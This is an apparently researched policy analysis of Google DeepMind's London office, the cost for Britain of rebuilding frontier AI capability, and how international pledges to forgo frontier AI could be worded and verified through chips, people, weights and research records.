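| Data | Unknown | Yes: Google's pretraining job includes the data pipeline | Unknown | The public text, which Abecassis and colleagues consider most of it |
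| Legal ownership | Unknown: the research agreements are private | Unknown, for the same reason | Probably not, by DeepMind's accounts | Unknown for existing rights |

The office has access to nearly everything but probably owns very little. It is unclear whether the office holds the weights, partly because a copy may well be in Britain. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in 2025, and could run Gemini there for British customers. Even so, the researchers don't control that building and may never have logged in to its servers.

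### The day Google leaves

If Google decided to leave Britain and cancelled its London staff's logins, they would lose access within minutes to the model weights, the cluster, the shared code, the training data, the logs of past runs and Google's internal AI assistants. Google can also lock their laptops remotely. The British government could lose its priority access to Google's models as well, since its agreement with the company is not legally binding.

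Google couldn't close its British office immediately. British law requires at least 45 days of consultation before an employer makes 100 or more people redundant, so most of the staff would stay on the payroll for weeks with nothing to work on. Noncompete agreements might bind some of them for up to a year.

DeepMind Technologies Limited would probably not survive as an independent business. It had assets of £545 million at the end of 2023, but its income came from other Alphabet companies. In its 2023 accounts, the directors treated the company as able to pay its debts because Google LLC had promised in writing to support it for at least twelve months. Google would still own its shares, so any money left after the company paid its debts would go to Google.

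The researchers would still know how to design an experiment, what a healthy training run looks like and which ideas had failed at full scale. Knowledge of those failures rarely appears in print, and it goes out of date. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a researcher who heard nothing new during a one-year noncompete would need about six times as much compute as her former colleagues to reach the same result. The actual gap would be smaller, because she would learn something from papers and friends.

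She might also leave the country. Google could offer her a job in Paris, Zurich or Mountain View, and if she is a foreigner on a sponsored visa, she would normally have 60 days to find another sponsor. Nearby rivals would want to hire her too. If Anthropic and OpenAI each still have around 200 people in London, they have room there for about 940 more between them, which is close to the lower estimate of DeepMind's whole British workforce. The staff's skills might therefore stay in King's Cross but be held, in practice, by two other American firms.

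If only OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew, the damage to Britain's supply of skilled people would be smaller, because DeepMind could hire many of them. A US government order covering all three firms would be much worse, because no large employer nearby could hire their staff.

### What Britain would need to start again

Suppose that 200 of the former DeepMind staff agreed to work for a British laboratory, and that the government wanted a model trained with 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Employing the staff at OpenAI's cost of £2.3 million per person would cost £460 million a year. At the lower figures estimated for DeepMind, it would cost £100 million to £200 million a year.

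The training run would occupy 10,000 H100s for 289 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It would need almost a year and a half to complete the run, running nothing else. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish in 29 days and would draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. That is four times the capacity that Computer Weekly found at Cobalt Park, the site OpenAI had named for Stargate UK.

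The final training run would cost less than the experiments leading up to it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that final training runs accounted for a minority of it. Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its former researchers would have at most a sixteenth of that, so they would have to choose much more carefully which ideas to test.

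Data would cost less than chips. The team could collect public web text in months, and commissioning 100,000 practice tasks at the usual $200 to $2,000 each would cost $20 million to $200 million. The team would have no users' conversations to learn from, but it could train its model on the outputs of a Chinese model with published weights, or start from that model and skip pretraining. Starting from that model would be the fastest route to a working system. Britain would again depend on a foreign developer's work, but without the risk that someone could switch it off.

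Power might take longest to secure. The site at Loughton that Microsoft abandoned in October won't have a grid connection until the 2030s. A British laboratory could rent chips in Norway instead, and its first model might then take one to two years, including the wait for noncompetes to expire. But most of the companies with enough chips to rent are American, and if Washington had ordered Google to leave, it might give them the same order.

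### Sharing the cost with other states

The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest estimate of what states without a frontier firm would need. They compare four choices for a middle-sized country: buying access to closed models, adopting models with published weights, backing a national champion, or building a model jointly with other countries. They expect national champions, which would include a laboratory of former DeepMind staff, to stay behind the frontier at great expense to each country, because they duplicate each other's infrastructure.

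The leading training run is projected to cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster $10.8 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. One gigafactory would have enough chips for the 29-day run above if they matched H100s.

Sharing the training of a model makes sense because training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries could train a model together, then each run its own copy. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and members would receive rights to the model in return for money, chips, data or people.

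The projected costs are uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues began with an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, and multiplied it by 2.4 each year, the rate at which costs grew from 2016 to 2024. They left out researchers' pay and advised caution about the results. Anthropic's chief executive had expected far higher costs, $5 billion to $10 billion for a run in 2026. The calculation above gives about $140 million for a 10^26 run, an eighth of the blueprint's figure for 2026, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says that some models below that size advanced the frontier. So the blueprint may overstate the cost of one good model, while its figures for clusters are a better guide to the cost of keeping up.

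The blueprint's argument about people is weaker. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries outside the United States and China, and suggests that these countries could "call home" many of them. But that count includes anyone who came from such a country, even someone who settled in California decades ago. It also relies on citations, while much of the skill of pretraining belongs to engineers who publish little. Britain would be better placed after a withdrawal than this statistic implies, because the engineers would already live there.

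Chips are the harder problem. The blueprint advises members not to rent from foreign companies for long, but it acknowledges in a note that even the members' own data centres would depend on American chips. A joint project would protect its members from losing access to a model, but not from losing the next shipment of hardware.

Some British critics doubt that the country should try to become less dependent. Saqib Bhatti, a former Conservative technology minister, argued for working with the United States instead, according to Shehadi's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*. The University of Cambridge brief objects to building first and looking for customers later. It argues that AI capability can't be stored, because models go out of date and researchers lose touch with practical limits unless people use their work. Without British buyers, a new laboratory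 could move abroad or sell itself to a foreign owner, as DeepMind did.

### Whose achievement is DeepMind?

In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* (2026) named Hassabis the most influential person in British technology and described DeepMind as "a true homegrown success story". There is a good case for counting DeepMind as national capability, because three founders started it in London, its researchers there worked out the Chinchilla rule, and the people it has trained are a reason other firms come to the city. Constantin reports that Mike Wiseman of the property company British Land told CNBC the rush for London offices was "all about talent".

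Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, disagrees and says the laboratory belongs wholly to Google. The events of 2026 support him on who is in charge, because staff in London could not decide who would use Gemini, a model they had helped to build. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use it on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and Kirsch publicly dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". In May some London staff began a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

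The British government has tried to welcome American laboratories while depending on them less. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April that AI sovereignty meant "reducing over-dependencies" in areas of national priority, and denied that this was isolationism. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, warned against becoming a "vassal state". A few months earlier, the University of Cambridge brief had argued that Britain's research was building capability for overseas businesses, and that the country's agreements with American firms provided access without teaching British organisations to do the work themselves. It suggested asking those firms for joint development and knowledge transfer.

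Pressure for a British alternative grew after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. By October, George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, was arguing that Britain needed its own systems because foreign ones could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Technology executives had already asked the government for £20 billion by September (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), which would roughly cover the largest cluster in the blueprint's projection for 2028. The government's plan is worth £1.1 billion (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*), about a quarter of the projected cost of the leading cluster for 2026.

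Money meant for British firms can end up supporting foreign-owned ones. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's main AI fund are American-owned. These companies may still employ people in Britain and train them well. But a minister who wants to know what would remain after a withdrawal needs to count them separately, and for the same reason should start from Kirsch's view of DeepMind, which is that Google can remove everything except the people.

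### Hassabis's former lieutenants

The Financial Times found that none of Hassabis's former lieutenants at DeepMind is building a British frontier model. If DeepMind's staff are a national asset, one might have expected some of them to start a British competitor by now. Many former staff have gone elsewhere, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft, and Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and co-founded the American company Reflection AI in 2024.

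David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is the closest thing to an exception. He left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round and is now valued at $5.1 billion. In 2025 Silver, a specialist in reinforcement learning, wrote an essay with the computer scientist Richard Sutton arguing that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, rather than mostly from human data as today's models do. A company built on that idea may not be trying to make a general-purpose model of the current kind, so the newspaper can leave it out and still be right, though its finding could soon be out of date if the idea works.

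The finding is good evidence that skill in an overseas office does not turn into a national frontier firm by itself, but much weaker evidence about whether the office has the skill. A researcher who wants to train the largest models can already do so at DeepMind, with Google's chips, or join Anthropic and get equity before it goes public. Few would give that up to spend two years trying to get a grid connection for a new firm. A search limited to lieutenants can also miss the less senior engineers who keep training runs going.

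Lack of money for a single training run did not hold Silver back. At $2 per GPU-hour, his $1.1 billion would pay for nearly eight runs of 10^26 operations. Mistral's founders started in 2023 with about a tenth as much.

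## Which parts must a pledge name, and could each be checked?

If David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence ever trained a general-purpose model in London, a British pledge to forgo frontier AI would cover it under almost any wording. Google DeepMind is a harder case, because its researchers work in London while its owner and its chips are elsewhere. Whether the pledge covered DeepMind would depend on how the drafters linked a private firm's work to the signing state.

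### How arms treaties attach duties to states

Treaties bind governments, so each treaty needs a rule about which activities a government must answer for. Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them, and not to receive control over them "directly, or indirectly". The article on inspections is wider. In UNODA's text of the treaty, it covers peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere".

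Territory refers to physical location. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority, which can extend to a company on its register or a ship under its flag. Control means being in charge in practice, as when a government runs a reactor in another country.

The United States has kept nuclear bombs at bases in Germany for decades. It and its allies maintain that Germany complies with Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because American forces control the bombs in peacetime, though other members of the treaty disagree. A Claude model that Amazon runs in Frankfurt is in a similar position, since the model file is on German soil but no German authority can use it. Under a pledge worded like Article II, Germany could argue that it had acquired nothing.

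The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals more directly with companies and individuals. Its members must destroy the chemical weapons they own or possess, and any in a place under their jurisdiction or control, even if those weapons belong to someone else. According to the OPCW, which oversees the convention, members must also pass laws forbidding individuals and companies to do anything the convention prohibits.

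Those laws must also cover a member's citizens abroad. Article VII extends them to banned activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", and the OPCW records which members have complied. A German chemist who makes nerve agent in another country therefore commits a crime under German law. But "natural persons" are human beings, so this duty does not extend to a German company's foreign subsidiary. In a multinational's overseas laboratory, German law would have to cover the German staff but not their non-German colleagues. The convention also obliges members to give one another legal assistance, which would matter a lot for AI.

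### What the AI proposals restrict

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban each member state and "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. These limits are far below the frontier. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the draft would allow.

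The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, but not applications such as drug discovery. Members must not help with banned research anywhere, and forbidden help includes "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". The commentary explains the long list with a case very like the London team's, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second country, who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for stopping the activity on its side.

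The draft agreement doesn't define jurisdiction, and its articles on training and research don't mention a member's citizens abroad. In practice, the United States would be responsible for a British researcher in California, but that works only if the United States has signed. Members would not sell AI chips to non-member states, but firms in those states could still rent monitored chips in member states.

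*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the text. It has the same limits but replaces the American and Chinese leadership with an international agency. The agency could track both the jobs and the whereabouts of researchers who used to do restricted work, which would make it easier to notice when a team had moved to another country.

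Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that inspectors had found to be following common safety rules. Each member government would regulate all models trained on its territory and models from companies headquartered there. American companies would also have to report large computing jobs that foreign customers run in their data centres. The headquarters rule could plausibly put DeepMind under either Britain or the United States, because the laboratory is headquartered in London and its parent in California.

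Most other proposals also limit training compute, but the limits vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, reports limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Drafters choose compute because governments can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of training data, and new methods are even harder to quantify.

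### Two states to test the wordings on

Five short pledges, each tested on two countries, show what difference the wording makes. The first country is Britain, where Google DeepMind is based in London. The second is the United Arab Emirates, whose company G42 appears to control chips in New York State equal to about 72,000 H100s. The UAE case assumes that G42 trains a frontier model on those chips using 10^26 operations, which would take about 40 days. It excludes the data centres G42 is building in the UAE.

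### "No large training run on our territory"

Britain could probably sign this pledge without changing anything. No public evidence suggests that Google trains its largest models in Britain, and the London engineers who help rescue training runs abroad could continue. The United Arab Emirates could sign too, because G42's training run would take place in New York.

Whether this wording forbids too much depends on the compute limit. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in a little over five days, so a university could break the pledge by training a model of the weather or of proteins. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to exempt such work. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The pledge should also count the whole training run, even if only part of it takes place in the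 country.

### "No frontier firm incorporated here"

This wording works for the Emirates. G42 is an Emirati company, so the pledge would apply to it in New York as much as in Abu Dhabi. But a firm can change its legal home, as Manus did when it left China.

The result depends on what "frontier firm" means. DeepMind Technologies Limited is on the British register, but it has no chips of any value, doesn't employ the researchers and probably doesn't own the models. If a frontier firm is one that trains or owns frontier models, Britain may have none, even though more than a thousand people work at DeepMind there. If the term covers every company in the same group, Ireland would have to close OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, where none of the announced jobs involves building a model.

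### "No resident or national may take part"

This is the only one of the five that applies to people wherever they go. DeepMind's London staff would have to stop working on Gemini, whoever employed them and wherever the chips were. A British engineer in Mountain View would also have to stop, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention would require her to stop making nerve agent.

But her work would be legal in California. Britain could prosecute her if she came home, but the United States would be unlikely to extradite her, because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. The outcome for the Emirates is uncertain. G42 could staff a New York run entirely with people who are neither citizens nor residents of the Emirates, but its directors in Abu Dhabi would presumably approve the budget, and a court might count that as taking part.

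"Take part" could also cover too many people. An electrician at a data centre takes part in training, and so does a freelancer who rates a chatbot's answers. The government's own AI Security Institute tests unreleased models and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and the pledge, read strictly, would forbid that too. The pledge would need to name the work it covers, such as designing a model or running its training.

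### "No frontier weights held here"

A ban on holding weights inside a country would affect Google's British customers but not its researchers in London, who could log in to weights stored abroad and continue as before. G42 could keep its weights in New York. A British hospital could not run a frontier model on its own machines, even if it had no intention of building one. The pledge would also rule out domestic inference capacity, one of the main rewards that treaty proposals offer for restraint.

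No government could fully keep this promise either, because anyone can download the weights of models such as Kimi K2. The wording does reflect a real risk, since a state with the weights can train the model further. The MIRI draft limits post-training to address this, but lets people keep using existing models.

### "No frontier research here"

Under this pledge, the part of DeepMind's office that contributes to Gemini would close, while Google's sales staff and local servers would stay. An Emirati pledge would cover a G42 research team in Abu Dhabi but not one in New York. The pledge might also not cover a country that only provides the site. For example, a foreign firm could use established methods to train a very large model in Norway without anyone there doing research.

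A definition that covered every useful idea would be so broad that it would have covered the two people in Edinburgh who came up with RMSNorm. Much research on making AI safer also involves experiments on the strongest available models. The MIRI draft tries to limit the harm with a standing office that would answer researchers' questions about what was allowed and move the boundary as the science changed. The version with the international agency is broader because it restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas the MIRI draft restricts such research only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine the treaty's checks.

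### London, Texas and Frankfurt

In the example at the start, a London team designs a model, the team's Delaware employer trains it in Texas, and servers in Frankfurt run it for European customers. Suppose the model is above the limit and all three governments have signed the same pledge.

| Wording | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large training run on our territory | Breach | No breach | No breach |
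| No frontier firm incorporated here | Breach | Only if a local subsidiary counts | Only if a local subsidiary counts |
| No resident or national may take part | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach |
| No frontier weights held here | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| No frontier research here | No breach, if London did all the design | Breach | No breach |

Under a ban on research, the United States would be in compliance even though it trained the model and its company owns it. Under a ban on weights, Britain would be in compliance even though the team there designed the model, while Germany would be in breach for answering customers' questions. Only the ban that applies to residents and nationals gives sensible results for all three countries, but it would also forbid the work of safety testers and freelancers.

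Of the three countries, only the United States has frontier AI. The cluster and the original weights are there, an American company owns the rights, and the US government could stop the service within hours, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The United States may need the London team for the next design, but it has many other researchers. Britain has people who could help to build another model if someone gave them enough chips. Germany has a copy of the weights within its borders but couldn't run it without the firm and the cloud company.

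A better pledge would therefore treat Britain and Germany differently, although both are host states. It could consist of three promises:

- Nobody may train a model above the limit on chips in our country.
- No company incorporated or managed in our country may train one anywhere.
- Nobody working in our country may design such a model, or run or direct its training, wherever the chips are.

The Texas run would break the promise about chips, and the Delaware company would break the one about companies. Britain would be in breach because of the London team's work and would have to stop that work. Germany would comply as long as the Frankfurt servers only answered questions, but it would still need to check, because a thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit on post-training in about three days.

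The same promises would cover G42 in New York and a foreign firm's training run in Norway, but not the British engineer in Mountain View. If the United States had signed, it would be responsible for her, and if it hadn't, Britain could do little about her anyway.

Britain would give up a lot by making this promise. DeepMind could keep working in London on applications such as drug discovery, but it would have to move or end its Gemini work there. If the United States had not signed, Google could offer the London staff jobs in California. Britain would have kept its promise, but the world might have just as many frontier models. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China partly for this reason.

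### What inspectors could see in each country

Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on frontier research. Eight help to uncover secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on chips and models. MIRI wants a halt, so its researchers have a reason to hope that governments could verify one, but Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods need years of development and that all of this depends on some cooperation from the inspected countries.

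Checking is also harder at an overseas office, because the parent holds many of the useful records. The table lists the parts roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Part | What the host state could examine itself | What it would need from the parent or home state |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Chips, buildings and electricity use in the country | Records of jobs that the office ran on chips abroad |
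| Legal ownership | Company register and tax files | Licences and agreements between foreign affiliates |
| Pretraining know-how | Staff lists, job histories and interviews | Logs of what each person did during a run |
| Research ideas | Office computers, meetings and research plans | The firm's shared code and experiment records |
| Data | Local files and suppliers' contracts | The full training set |
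| Model weights | Copies that the firm has declared | A list of every other copy |

### Chips and the log of their work

A government can count chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would submit a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would compare the register with what they found on site, and governments could begin these visits immediately. Later, chips might confirm their own location by responding to signals from servers in known places, since a very quick response shows that the chip can't be far away.

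Finding out what the chips are doing takes more work. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator logs every job. Inspectors pick some of the jobs, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. They then add up the chip time that the log doesn't account for and check whether it would be enough for a banned run.

CoreWeave's Norwegian site could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if its chips ran at 40% of top speed, as before. Inspectors would need a reliable explanation for at least 37% of that total under a ban at 10^26 operations, and for at least 99.4% under a ban at 10^24. A lower limit would cover more models but make the accounting much more demanding.

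Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could answer users' questions with little contact between them, but could not train a large model together efficiently. This would suit a country like Germany, which would want to keep its inference servers.

Britain could use these methods to confirm that nobody was training a frontier model in Britain. To learn whether London staff were directing a run in Texas, it would need the scheduler's records, which show who started, changed or stopped each job. Google or its cloud provider would have those records, probably outside Britain.

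### Owners and people

Anyone can check a company's basic ownership at Companies House. Licences and research agreements between affiliates are private, but the British tax authority can demand to see much of this paperwork. A pledge that named incorporation would therefore be easy to verify, though for a company like DeepMind Technologies Limited, incorporation would reveal little about what its researchers can do.

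People are harder to count than companies, but their number can be estimated. The MIRI draft adds up the contributors listed in several developers' technical reports, allows for firms that publish no lists, and estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It also estimates that a few hundred of them are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A government could plausibly keep in touch with groups of that size.

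Inspectors could interview these people, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher also suggests asking five or more employees from different departments to sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This costs very little, but a determined organisation could produce false statements. Full-time auditors would provide better evidence, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had similar resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

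An auditor in DeepMind's London office could sit in on meetings and notice who was on call for a training run. The host state has the advantage in checking on staff, because they live under its law and it can talk to them without permission from headquarters in California. It can also protect whistleblowers. The MIRI draft would cancel any part of a confidentiality agreement that prevented an employee from reporting a violation. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

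Inspections cannot remove engineers' skills. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments set up a centre to pay the country's nuclear scientists for peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. A host state that closed a frontier laboratory could do something similar for the laboratory's engineers. Otherwise, the most experienced would have good reason to leave for a country that had not signed the pledge.

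### Ideas, data and weights

Inspectors could check for banned research by requiring a declared laboratory to let an AI system read its code, experiment logs and documents. The system would report only possible violations, such as a new training method, so human inspectors would not see the firm's other secrets. Scher thinks such automated checks are the best way to monitor declared organisations, but the AI system might be incompetent or easy to fool.

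Inspectors could also review any large training run before it started. The MIRI draft would allow such runs to use only methods from an approved list, so a laboratory that had developed a new method in breach of the ban could not use it openly on a monitored cluster. Testing finished models gives weaker evidence. If models improved when nobody was supposed to be using more compute or new methods, somebody was probably breaking the rules, but the scores would not show whether the ideas had come from London or California.

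Training data is harder to judge. Inspectors would first have to confirm that the files they were reading were the ones the developer had used, and the methods for this are not ready. They would then need a rule about what counts as a forbidden improvement. It could limit the share of AI-written text, for example, but a better choice of web pages would be difficult to define, let alone forbid.

A declared copy of the weights is fairly easy to check. Many AI chips have a protected mode that can show which program and weights are running, so an inspector could confirm that a server in Frankfurt was using the model the firm had declared. However, the chips may not yet be secure enough to rely on against a capable state. Proving that no undeclared copy exists is probably impossible, because copying a file leaves no visible trace. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding one data centre so closely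 that weights can't leave it, then watching that building. A firm that runs its model on several companies' clouds would have to close most of its locations to do this.

### What the host state would need from the home state

A British inspector who wanted to know what the London office had contributed to a Gemini run would need the code changes, job records and internal messages. London staff can probably open many of these, but Google controls the accounts. If the US government treated the code as controlled technology, Google could also need an American licence to show it to a foreign inspector.

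Britain's one independent option would be to let a foreign firm run a research office there only if inspectors could read the logs of that office's work. The firm might accept this if the alternative was to close the office. But the logs would still come from the firm, so Britain would need American officials, or inspectors with access to the American clusters, to check that they were complete.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty of legal assistance would be a good model for this: under an AI treaty, the home state could promise to obtain records from the parent whenever a host state had a reasonable question about a local office. The two versions of the MIRI treaty differ on who else would see the answers. In one, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, while in the other, the international agency keeps information about declared runs to itself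 unless it finds a violation. Google would surely prefer the second, since the first would give Chinese officials a detailed view of its training.

### Are limits on chips enough?

Belfield argues for building the whole system around chips, for practical reasons. A frontier training run needs a huge, expensive site that is hard to hide. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while the items that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that broke its promise would fall behind once deliveries stopped. On this view, the other parts of frontier capability don't need their own rules, because data, ideas and experienced people can't be put to use without chips. DeepMind's London staff would be left without chips if Google withdrew.

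The other side replies that better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, a point that Finke concedes. The MIRI draft relies on the older estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after a little over four years, because

3^4.2 ≈ 100.

At the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimated more recently, this would take about two and a half years. The draft estimates that 16 H100s can do 10^22 operations in about a week, and clusters of that size would not be monitored. A government would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips or restrict the research that made them so productive. A single large advance could also leave it little time to react. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

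These dates are probably too early, because the largest improvements seem to help less on small clusters. Chip limits could therefore remain effective for longer than the simple calculation implies, though not indefinitely. Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

Weights pose a separate problem for a chip limit, because a finished model needs no further training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. The eight-chip server that can hold a model the size of Kimi K2 has only about half the computing power that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The draft's rules would not prevent people from running such models, but are meant to stop them from making the models much better. According to the draft,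 governments would also need to control inference if a future model were dangerous merely to run.

Restrictions on research would be more intrusive than chip limits, since inspectors would have to read scientists' code and question them about their work. They are also easier to break unnoticed, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster large enough to test a new idea. A ban could still greatly reduce frontier research without perfect checks, because most researchers and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

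What a pledge must name to cover an overseas office depends mainly on which governments have signed. If the United States enforced a limit on chips, the London team could not train a frontier model on American clusters, and Britain would not at first need a separate rule about researchers. If only the countries hosting overseas offices signed, a limit on chips would stop almost nothing, because most of the chips are in the United States. A British pledge made before an American one would therefore have to name the work of people in Britain, while one made afterwards could begin with chips and add research as methods for checking it improved.

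AI agents could make a rule about people less useful. Scher expects agents to eventually do most AI research, perhaps all of it, and notes that a secret project would then need chips but no human experts. A firm could close its London research team and give the same work to agents on servers in Texas. Britain would still have a promise about the people working in London, but the research would continue under American jurisdiction.
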